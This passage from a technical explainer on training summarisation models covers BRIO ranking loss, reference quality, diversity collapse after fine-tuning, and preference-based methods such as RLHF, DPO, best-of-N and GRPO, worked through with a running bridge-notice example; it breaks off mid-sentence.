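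Searching harder for probable summaries made BART's results worse. BART normally writes with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial summaries side by side. Its ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.29 with 4 partial summaries to 42.79 with 100.

BRIO, the training method that gives the paper its title, adds a loss for putting candidates in the wrong order. The model first generates a set of candidates for each text. The program sorts them by their ROUGE score against the reference, so that $S_1$ is the best, and computes a length-adjusted log-probability for each:

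$$f(S) = \frac{\log P(S \mid x)}{|S|^{\alpha}},$$

where $|S|$ is the candidate's length and $\alpha$ controls the adjustment. The ranking loss compares every pair in which $S_i$ ranks above $S_j$:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j > i} \max\bigl(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better candidate already scores higher by at least the margin $(j-i)\lambda$, which is larger for candidates further apart in the ranking. Otherwise, training raises the better candidate's score and lowers the worse one's. The full loss, $L + \gamma L_{\text{rank}}$, keeps the maximum-likelihood loss $L$ because a model trained on ranking alone can no longer write summaries.

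After this training, the model gave the better of the two candidates a higher probability 79.6 per cent of the time. With $\gamma$ set to 100, its ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 44.29 to 47.78, a record at the time. On XSum, starting from PEGASUS, the score rose from 47.46 to 49.07. A wider beam search now helped slightly instead of hurting. The model also stopped writing "click here", probably because candidates with that phrase rarely had high ROUGE scores.

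These gains are smaller than they may look. The 79.6 per cent figure covers only the best and worst candidates, which are easy to tell apart. Across 16 of the model's own candidates, the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE rose from 0.05 to 0.18, which is still weak.

The larger problem is that BRIO still judges every candidate by its overlap with the single reference. Suppose the reference for the bridge item is A and the candidates are B, C and D. Their ROUGE-1 scores against A are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.92, so BRIO ranks the false summary D first. Start from a model that gives C a probability of 0.15 and D 0.10. Both have twelve words, so with $\alpha = 1$ their length-adjusted log-probabilities are −0.158 and −0.192. With a margin of 0.01, this pair costs

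$$-0.158 - (-0.192) + 0.01 = 0.044.$$

The penalty disappears only when D is about 13 per cent more probable than C. Here the ranking loss would teach the model to prefer the writers' mistake to a true summary, whereas maximum likelihood teaches it to make the mistake as often as the writers do.

Liu and colleagues also ranked candidates by BERTScore instead of ROUGE, and the model's ROUGE scores improved almost as much. They take this as a sign that BRIO does not merely exploit a quirk of one metric. But both metrics measure resemblance to the same reference, and the reported gains are increases in that resemblance.

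### Better references from stronger models

The quality of the old references has become a more pressing problem with newer models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, to compare dataset references with summaries from Olmo 3, a family of open models. They tested two finished versions with seven billion parameters: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. GPT-4.1 mini chose Think's summary over the reference 98 per cent of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 96 per cent on XSum, and chose Instruct's 95 per cent of the time on both. On Reddit TL;DR, the figures were lower, at 38 per cent for Think and 78 per cent for Instruct.

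A language model may favour the style of other language models, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, the large gap on news is consistent with the flaws in those references, which often depend on a headline or contain facts missing from the article. Human labellers had already preferred an article's first three sentences to its highlights.

An obvious response is to replace the references. Yixin Liu, who led the work on BRIO, tried this with another team in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned BART on about 10,000 GPT-3.5 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, then on 100 to 1,000 further examples. In some versions, these were additional references. In others, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained its assessment of a set of candidate summaries and ranked them, and BART trained on that ranking with a loss like BRIO's.

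Expert readers judged the best resulting model, which has about 350 million parameters, to be as good as GPT-3.5 or better in half of cases, compared with 4 per cent for BART trained on the original highlights. In GPT-based comparisons, a BART trained on GPT-3.5's rankings also beat one trained to imitate GPT-4's summaries. Unlike ROUGE, a judge that reads the article can in principle reject "eight months".

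But GPT-3.5 judged the small models' summaries to be better than its own, while human experts still found subtle shortcomings in the small models' work. Liu and colleagues concluded that language models were poor judges of systems so close in quality.

Replacing the references can also reduce variety. In theory, a smaller model could learn from a strong model's whole distribution over summaries. Computing a loss over every possible summary is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues generated one reference per article by always picking the strong model's most probable next token. If a model with the human writers' probabilities wrote references for the thousand bridge notices in this way, every one would resemble A. This would remove the mistake in D, but it would also remove B and C. The training data would then have no variety for the average over many texts to preserve, and the one-point target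 would describe that data accurately.

### How fine-tuning narrows the outputs

Karouzos and colleagues measured how the variety of Olmo 3's outputs changed when its developers fine-tuned it on text from other models. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources. On 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. Averaged over the tasks, after supervised fine-tuning, Think's outputs had 62 per cent less variety than the pretrained model's, and Instruct's had 38 per cent less.

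For summaries, they also report an effective number of different outputs among the 16, which is 1 if all the outputs are identical and 16 if the outputs have nothing in common. The table gives this number at the supervised fine-tuning stage, before any preference training, with the share of comparisons won against the dataset's reference in brackets.

| Model | Reddit TL;DR | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
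|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 4.2 (26%) | 3.2 (48%) | 5.2 (27%) |
| Think, after SFT | 2.2 (32%) | 1.6 (97%) | 1.6 (96%) |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 (72%) | 2.4 (20%) | 3.2 (52%) |

On news, Think's summaries became much better and much more alike. Some of the lost variety presumably came from bad summaries. Instruct regained some variety even though it started from the less varied Think model. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety, and that the breadth of the references matters. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two datasets also differ in content and in whether the examples include reasoning.

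Karouzos and colleagues also stopped Think from writing out its reasoning before it answered. They concluded that this did not restore variety on any kind of task, but variety did increase in their own summarisation results. The effective number rose to 3.0 on Reddit TL;DR, 2.5 on CNN/DailyMail and 2.2 on XSum. Win rates fell to 20, 56 and 78 per cent respectively, so at least some of the extra variety came from worse summaries.

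Narrowing is common outside summarisation too. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models with the standard loss on a set of general instructions, then had them continue stories and answer short open-ended prompts. They scored the overlap in words and phrases between a model's responses to the same prompt from 0 to 100. The overlap increased in 11 of 12 comparisons. For a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, it rose from 11 to 23 on stories and from 13 to 45 on short prompts, although a language model rated the responses higher in quality after fine-tuning.

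They suggest two causes: the model neglects patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets alternatives that it learned in pretraining. To test this, they tried one loss that gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens and another, called GEM, that limits forgetting. Each reduced the overlap, and a combination of the two, named TOFU, reduced it most. On short prompts, Mistral's overlap was 21 with TOFU and 45 with the standard loss, while quality was slightly lower with TOFU (4.0 against 4.2 out of 5). The results fit the explanation, but any loss that discourages confident predictions would probably increase variety, even if something else had reduced it.

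The standard loss never stops taking probability from every alternative, in proportion to its current share. GEM, from Li and colleagues, uses a sharpened copy of the model's predictions to set how much each alternative loses, which protects the rarer ones. With the simplest form of GEM and the setting from the paper's experiments, a training step on summary A would lower "Shopkeepers" by 0.10 instead of 0.15 and "From" by 0.20 instead of 0.25, and raise "Hill" by 0.30 instead of 0.40.

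An eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on general instructions had an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the standard loss. Entropy is higher when the next token is harder to predict. The quality of single answers to chat prompts was about the same with both.

GEM preserves rare mistakes as well as rare good summaries. A model that reached the minimum of GEM's loss would spread its predictions more evenly than the data. For the thousand bridge notices, it would write A 39 per cent of the time, B 28, C 20 and D 13, so the false summary would become more common than it was among the human writers. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that fine-tuning stops before a model reaches that minimum, so the real effect would be smaller. But the false summary would still become more common, because a loss that uses only the references can't distinguish the rarer summaries that are true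 from those that are false.

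## How does training on choices between candidates work?

Anyone who reads the bridge item next to C and D can see that C is true and D is false, although human writers produce both fairly rarely. Preference-based training relies on such judgments. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, models write candidate summaries of a text and labellers compare them in pairs. A reward model then learns to predict the labellers' choices, and the summarising model is trained to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Most later methods simplify or replace one of these steps.

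### Collecting the comparisons

For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues took candidate summaries from models fine-tuned on reference summaries, from models that had already had some preference training, and from the dataset's references. They collected 64,832 comparisons, a little under half of which were between the reference and a model's summary. In those comparisons, labellers were free to choose the model's summary over the reference.

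Labellers first read each of two summaries without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would probably have missed. Then they compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The reward model learned only from which summary they preferred, not how strongly.

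Two labellers who saw the same pair of summaries chose the same one 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Stiennon and colleagues still usually paid for only one judgment per pair, to cover more pairs. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness or difficult texts, but some is unavoidable when both summaries are good, because labellers could easily split evenly between them.

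The researchers repeated the process several times. Each time, they trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, used it to produce better policies, and sent summaries from those policies to the labellers. The new candidates were useful because a better model makes different mistakes. Once a model has stopped writing "eight months", it will learn very little from more comparisons with D.

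### Turning choices into scores

The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned summarising model, with an added layer that outputs a single number. This number is the reward, $r(x, y)$, for summary $y$ of text $x$. Labellers supply only choices, so training needs a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one summary to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

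$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If A, B and C each have a reward of 0 and D has a reward of −3, the model predicts that labellers will prefer A to D 95 per cent of the time and A to B half the time. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still starts from this decades-old rule for turning rewards into preference probabilities.

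If a labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss on that comparison is

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr).$$

A reward model that scores A and D equally has a loss of 0.69 when a labeller chooses A. If it scores A 3 points higher than D, the loss is 0.05 when a labeller chooses A and 3.05 when a labeller chooses D by mistake. If labellers choose A over D 95 times in 100, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 2.9 points higher. If they split evenly between A and B, the average loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores.

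The reward model can also predict choices between pairs of summaries that nobody compared. If A ties with B, and A beats D 95 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that B also beats D 95 per cent of the time. This makes efficient use of the labellers' work, as long as one score per summary describes their choices well.

A summary's reward is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other summaries of the same text. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every summary of a text changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the rewards so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

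### Training the policy on the scores

The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a model, called the policy, tries out outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The policy writes a summary of a post, and the reward model scores the complete summary. Another network, the value model, predicts this score. Training raises the probability of the summary's tokens if it scores higher than predicted and lowers their probability if it scores lower. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can usefully move these probabilities.

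This step needs texts but no reference summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could use 287,790 posts, more than twice as many as they had with suitable references. The policy also trains on its own summaries, which avoids exposure bias.

Training on the reward model's score alone would be risky, because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of summary and can be badly wrong about others. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

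$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling a summary's probability relative to the starting model lowers its reward by $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$, and halving it raises the reward by the same amount. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model, so the term is called a KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of summaries the reward model was trained on and discourages it from settling on a single output.

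The penalty is still standard. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same objective, but notes that some recent methods omit the penalty, for example when a program can check whether an answer is correct. A program cannot check a summary in this way.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

What would the policy look like if training worked perfectly? For one text, and writing $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the quantity to maximise is

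$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \right].$$

Multiply each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

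$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The sum on the right is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

For the bridge item, take a model that starts with the human writers' probabilities, set $\beta$ to 1, and use the rewards from before:

| Summary | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
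|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 55.2% |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 27.6% |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 16.6% |
| D (false) | 0.10 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.6% |

The probability of the false summary falls almost to zero. The probabilities of the valid summaries rise in proportion to make up the difference, so A is still twice as likely as B.

A policy that always wrote A would also avoid the mistake, but doubling the probability of A would incur a penalty of 0.69, giving an overall score of −0.69. The starting model does better, with no penalty and an average reward of −0.30, and the best policy scores −0.10. Without the penalty, always writing A would score as well as any other way of avoiding D, so training would not favour keeping B and C.

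A comparison shows how model-written summaries compare in quality. It does not set a single target, and it can leave equally good summaries tied. In BRIO, however, the ranking of candidates still depends on the single reference.

The result depends on the valid summaries having equal rewards, and on $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 10, D would still have a probability of 7.6 per cent. Stiennon and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which would make D's probability practically zero but would also magnify any small difference in reward between A, B and C. The formula only rescales the starting model's probabilities, so a good summary that the model almost never writes will stay rare unless its reward is very high.

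Real training also stops well short of this optimum. At the optimum, the higher a summary's reward, the more its probability has grown, so comparing how much two summaries' probabilities have changed shows which has the higher reward. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ranked pairs of responses, including summaries, that their trained policies had written in this way, and found that the rankings were no better than chance.

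### Best-of-N: choosing without further training

A reward model can also improve summaries without changing the policy. In best-of-N, a program samples N candidates from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the bridge example with N = 4, the program would return D only if all four samples were D, which happens once in 10,000 tries. If the program breaks ties at random, A, B and C again keep their proportions.

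Researchers often want to know how far this moves the output from the starting model, so that they can compare it with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues used the formula

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

We can derive the divergence of best-of-N sampling from ordinary sampling by giving each possible summary a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest reward. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, while the rank of the best of $N$ samples has probability density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is therefore the average of $\log (N u^{N-1})$ for the winning sample. The average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

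| N | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 5.2 |

The calculation treats rank as continuous, as if no summary ever came up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is an upper limit on the true divergence. It can be far too high when a few outputs have most of the probability. In the bridge example with N = 4, the formula gives 0.64, but the true divergence is 0.10. It is close to correct when every output is very unlikely and N is not too large, which is more typical of real summaries.

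Stiennon and colleagues' main policies had moved much further from the starting model than any of these, with divergences of 14 and 18. At the same average reward, labellers found summaries from best-of-N and from reinforcement learning about equally good, although best-of-N had stayed closer to the starting model. However, each best-of-N summary takes as much computation as N ordinary ones. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning a model on the winning candidates. Beirami and colleagues note that this was part of the training of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

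### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning with PPO uses four networks: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, all four were the same size. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons using only the policy and the starting model.

They started from the formula for the best policy, rearranged to give the reward:

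$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible summary, which is infeasible. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for all summaries of one text, so it cancels. Substituting the policy into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

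The policy now acts as its own reward model. Its implicit reward for a summary, $\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, depends on how much the summary's probability has changed since training began.

DPO trains on stored text, as supervised fine-tuning does, but its updates are different. To reduce the loss, the two methods move the parameters in these directions:

$$\text{SFT:} \quad \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

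$$\text{DPO:} \quad \beta\, \sigma\bigl(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\bigr) \bigl[ \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \bigr]$$

Supervised fine-tuning on A makes B, C and D less likely. DPO can instead train on a comparison in which A beat D. Both summaries begin "Hill Road bridge closes for eight", so their contributions to the update cancel over those six words. At the seventh word, the update raises the probability of "weeks" and lowers that of "months", and the probabilities of B and C do not change. In a real network, the same parameters affect every word, so the cancellation is less exact.

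The factor in front of the brackets makes each update smaller as the policy learns. With $\beta$ at 1, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the implicit reward of A is 3 higher than that of D. Supervised fine-tuning on A would keep raising A's probability until it reached 1. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without this factor can make a model's output degenerate.

If the dataset compared only A and D, A would end with 59.4 per cent and D with 0.6 per cent, while B and C would stay at 25 and 15 per cent. Training would reach the best policy in the earlier table only if the dataset also had comparisons linking B and C to A or D.

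The losing candidate supplies much of the information. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the winning summaries from Reddit TL;DR, it did not improve significantly. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two candidates' implicit rewards, so it can fall even if the winner becomes less likely. If A's probability fell from 50 to 25 per cent and D's from 10 to 0.25 per cent, the gap between their implicit rewards would again be 3. The lost probability could go to B and C, or to summaries that no labeller has judged. Tang and colleagues saw winning responses become less likely during training with a closely related loss, most steeply when the policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

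### When the candidates come from another model

DPO works on any stored comparisons, whichever model wrote the candidates. For their summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues reused Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, whose candidates came from a different but similarly trained model. This saved them the cost of new labelling. However, reused comparisons may cover mistakes the new model does not make and miss the ones it does. If a model tends to write "3 May" instead of "3 March", the comparison between A and D does little to correct it.

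*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) confirmed that models tend to give their own outputs a higher probability than other outputs. Candidates from another model are therefore a poor sample of what the model being trained is likely to write.

Tang and colleagues measured how much this matters on four sets of comparisons, including Stiennon and colleagues'. They trained a model with 11 billion parameters on the human choices and used its preferences as the ground truth. They then trained smaller policies offline and online with the same loss, IPO, which resembles DPO but aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser. The offline policies learned from the stored candidates. The online policies kept generating new candidates, and a preference model trained on the same stored comparisons chose between them.

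For a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summarisation than for two of the other three datasets. Both methods began with the same comparisons, so the online policies had no extra information about what people wanted.

Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause. They saved every candidate from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. On most datasets this hardly helped, so a wider range of candidates was not enough. Better candidates were not enough either, as offline policies trained on pairs from a finished online policy improved only slightly on the starting model. Results were better when at least one candidate in each pair came from the starting model. This suggests that a policy learns most from comparisons of the kind of text it currently writes.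 However, a model made all the judgements, and the policies were small even for 2024.

*CroCo* (2026) more recently found the same pattern when it trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO. Training on the model's own candidates usually helped, whereas training on a different model's candidates raised its scores by at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often did not improve them at all. But in *InCo-DPO* (2025), a base version of the model Mistral learned more from the candidates of a much stronger model than from its own, probably because its own were so poor. Models that had already learned to follow instructions still learned more from their own candidates.

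New candidates generated during training must also be judged, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out greatly increases the cost. A common compromise is to have the model write a large batch of candidates before DPO begins. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trained a model to carry out online research, did this to avoid the expense of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and pairing its two best attempts with its two worst gave about 21,000 comparisons. Developers can also repeat the cycle with the improved model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that an offline method with regularly updated data is in effect an online one.

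### Who or what does the choosing?

Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a lot of the researchers' time, and doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 per cent. Writing good summaries would have cost even more per example than collecting comparisons. This was too expensive, so the researchers never tested whether spending the same labour on better references would have worked as well.

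Many developers now use a language model as the judge. Lee and colleagues (2024) concluded in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that feedback from a model can work about as well as human feedback. They also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored each output during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined a model judge with methods such as DPO. At each training step, the policy writes new candidates and the judge picks the better one, so the comparisons reflect the policy's current outputs.

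A model can judge summaries cheaply, but its choices depend on how the prompt is worded. Rafailov and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to compare summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a PPO model. People preferred the DPO summaries 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them only 47 per cent of the time when the prompt asked just which summary covered the important points better, which would have reversed the result. When the prompt also asked for concision, GPT-4 preferred them 54 per cent of the time. With either prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as they agreed with one another. A model judge can therefore match the human agreement rate and still be systematically biased, in this case towards longer and more repetitive summaries.

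A judge can also score candidates instead of choosing between two of them. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's numerical scores matched human judgments more closely than its choices between pairs did. Scores also show how much better one candidate is, which a choice does not.

Scoring works best with explicit criteria, often called a rubric. Stiennon and colleagues wrote one for the labellers who rated finished summaries, though they did not train on those ratings. A summary could score at most five out of seven for accuracy if it contained anything, however small, that the post contradicted or did not mention. A substantial error meant a four. A labeller or model applying this rubric to D would have to lower its accuracy score for "eight months", no matter how well it read. A rubric makes the judge's standards visible and easier to correct,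 though it cannot settle every trade-off.

Today's rubrics are often instructions to a strong model. In one experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for research experiments, with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. The grading prompt told Opus to reason about each plan and write a detailed report before scoring it. Using Opus to score every plan during training would have been too expensive, so the method used Haiku as a judge instead and improved its grading with Opus's written feedback.

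Scores like these suit group-based reinforcement learning. The best-known version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which He, Qu and colleagues mention as the algorithm behind leading reasoning models. The policy generates several outputs for the same prompt, and GRPO compares each output's score with the group's average. This average replaces a value model's prediction, so training needs one fewer network.

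Suppose the policy writes eight summaries of the bridge item: four copies of A, two of B, one of C and one of D. With the same rewards as before, the average is −0.375, so each valid summary is 0.375 above the average and D is 2.625 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, then makes above-average summaries more likely and below-average ones less likely. The judge scores each summary separately, but the policy learns from how the scores compare. If all eight summaries had been valid, every difference would have been zero and the scores would not have changed the policy.

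The methods need different things and have different costs:

| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | Comparisons, a reward model and a value model | Heavy computation: about 320 days of work for one graphics processor (GPU) to train Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy |
| Best-of-N | Comparisons and a reward model | N candidates for every summary a user requests |
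| DPO on stored comparisons | Comparisons and a copy of the starting model | Little beyond ordinary fine-tuning, but the candidates may not resemble the model's own |
| DPO with new comparisons | A judge available throughout training | Repeated writing and judging of candidates |
| Group-based reinforcement learning | A reward model or a judge that gives scores | Several candidates per text, each of which needs a score |

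## Does learning from choices produce better summaries?

People usually prefer summaries from preference-trained models to summaries from models fine-tuned only on references, but it is less clear why. A preference-trained model has normally learned from more data than the model it is compared with, and the people who judge its summaries follow much the same instructions as the people whose choices trained it. The best-known experiments are also several years old and used far weaker models than today's, so their scores are out of date, but their comparisons between methods are still informative.

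### Ratings in place of ROUGE

Some early summarisers used reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) replaced ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's ratings. The ratings covered 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each article had four summaries from models and one made up of the highlights, and five crowdworkers rated each summary.

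ROUGE was poor at identifying good summaries. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if it had a high average rating and ranked in the top two of its set of five. Only 39 per cent of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good met this standard. The figure was 56 per cent for the new reward model, which scored summaries using the article but no reference.

They then trained an existing summariser with each reward in turn. With the learned reward, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but its average rating from three readers rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale of 1 to 3. The readers rated the new version higher for 75 per cent of the articles and lower for 15 per cent. The test covered only 20 articles, but little apart from the reward had changed.

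The reward affected only which sentences the system selected. A separate component, trained on reference summaries, then rewrote those sentences and could still get facts wrong. In one case, the article said the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to Floyd Mayweather.

### The 2020 result

Stiennon and colleagues used a much larger set of 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Labellers preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the dataset's reference summaries 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times that size, and about 70 per cent for a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters.

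Labellers also rated the summaries from one to seven for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The preference-trained models beat the supervised ones on all four, with the largest lead on coverage. The larger preference-trained model scored seven for overall quality 45 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the references or the supervised model of the same size. For the post about a date at the beach, the preference-trained model included that it was the poster's first date and that the poster was nervous, while the supervised model left out both details.

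Covering more takes more words, and the preference-trained models did write longer summaries, close to the limit of 48 tokens. To estimate how much this helped, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices. It works like the Bradley-Terry model, but with one score for each model and an extra term for length:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ beats model } j) = \sigma\left(s_i - s_j + c \log \frac{\ell_i}{\ell_j}\right),$$

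where $s_i$ is the score of model $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of its summary, and $c$ measures how much labellers favour length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. With this correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter model still beat the references about 65 per cent of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The correction for length may remove too much or too little. A longer summary that covers an important extra fact is better for most readers, so some of the advantage of length reflects real quality. The regression also assumes that extra length is worth the same whichever model wrote it.

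The gain did not come from copying more of the post. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, the preference-trained one shared slightly fewer two-word sequences with the posts than the supervised one. ROUGE did not reflect the gain, since the preference-trained models scored slightly lower on it, as in the 2019 experiment.

### From Reddit posts to news

Stiennon and colleagues also had their Reddit models summarise CNN/DailyMail articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from one to seven. All the models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters except T5, which has 11 billion.

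| Summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained only, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Preference-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on CNN/DailyMail | 300 | 5.40 |
| The highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, supervised on CNN/DailyMail | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

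The preference-trained model nearly matched a model fine-tuned on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. It did much better than the supervised Reddit model, which scored below a pretrained model that had only seen some examples. The labellers' standards seem to carry over to news better than the habits a model learns by imitating Reddit users.

However, matching the highlights is a low standard, because copying the first three sentences scores much higher. Among the preference-trained model's summaries, each extra 100 characters went with a rating 0.87 points higher. Extending that trend to the length of the highlights would give a score of about 6.5, the best in the table. But the model almost never wrote summaries that long, so the trend may not hold at that length.

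Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, repeated the test with LLaMA, an open model with seven billion parameters. They used the same Reddit references and comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against the references. On both Reddit and news, best-of-16 performed best, followed by reinforcement learning and then supervised fine-tuning. Outputs varied less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

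All three methods did worse on news, by similar amounts. The preference-trained model was therefore better on news mainly because it was already better on Reddit posts, not because it adapted better to a new kind of text. In a separate experiment on following instructions, reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to instructions very different from those in training. The change from Reddit posts to news may be too small to show this advantage.

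The reward model lost little accuracy in the move from Reddit to news. Its choices matched people's 75.8 per cent of the time on Reddit and 71.6 per cent on news, where people also agree less with one another. In best-of-16, the reward model selects from the supervised model's summaries, and the results fell by as much as the supervised model's did. Kirk and colleagues attributed the fall to worse summaries rather than worse selection.

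### Was the comparison fair?

The main objection to the 2020 result is that the supervised models learned only from Reddit users' own summaries, while the preference-trained models also learned from paid labellers' judgments. A fair test would have had the labellers spend as many hours writing good reference summaries as they spent judging, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford it.

The gap between 61 and 43 per cent therefore reflects both the method and the extra spending on data. It also reflects a difference in standards, because the labellers knew what the researchers wanted in a summary and the Reddit users did not.

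If a model wrote exactly like the reference writers, labellers would prefer its summaries to the references half the time. They already preferred the large supervised model's summaries 43 per cent of the time, so a larger one could gain little by imitating the references more closely.

A supervised model can do slightly better than its references by always writing the most probable summary. In the bridge example, suppose labellers prefer any of A, B and C to D 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise split evenly. A model that always writes A then beats a randomly chosen human summary with a probability of

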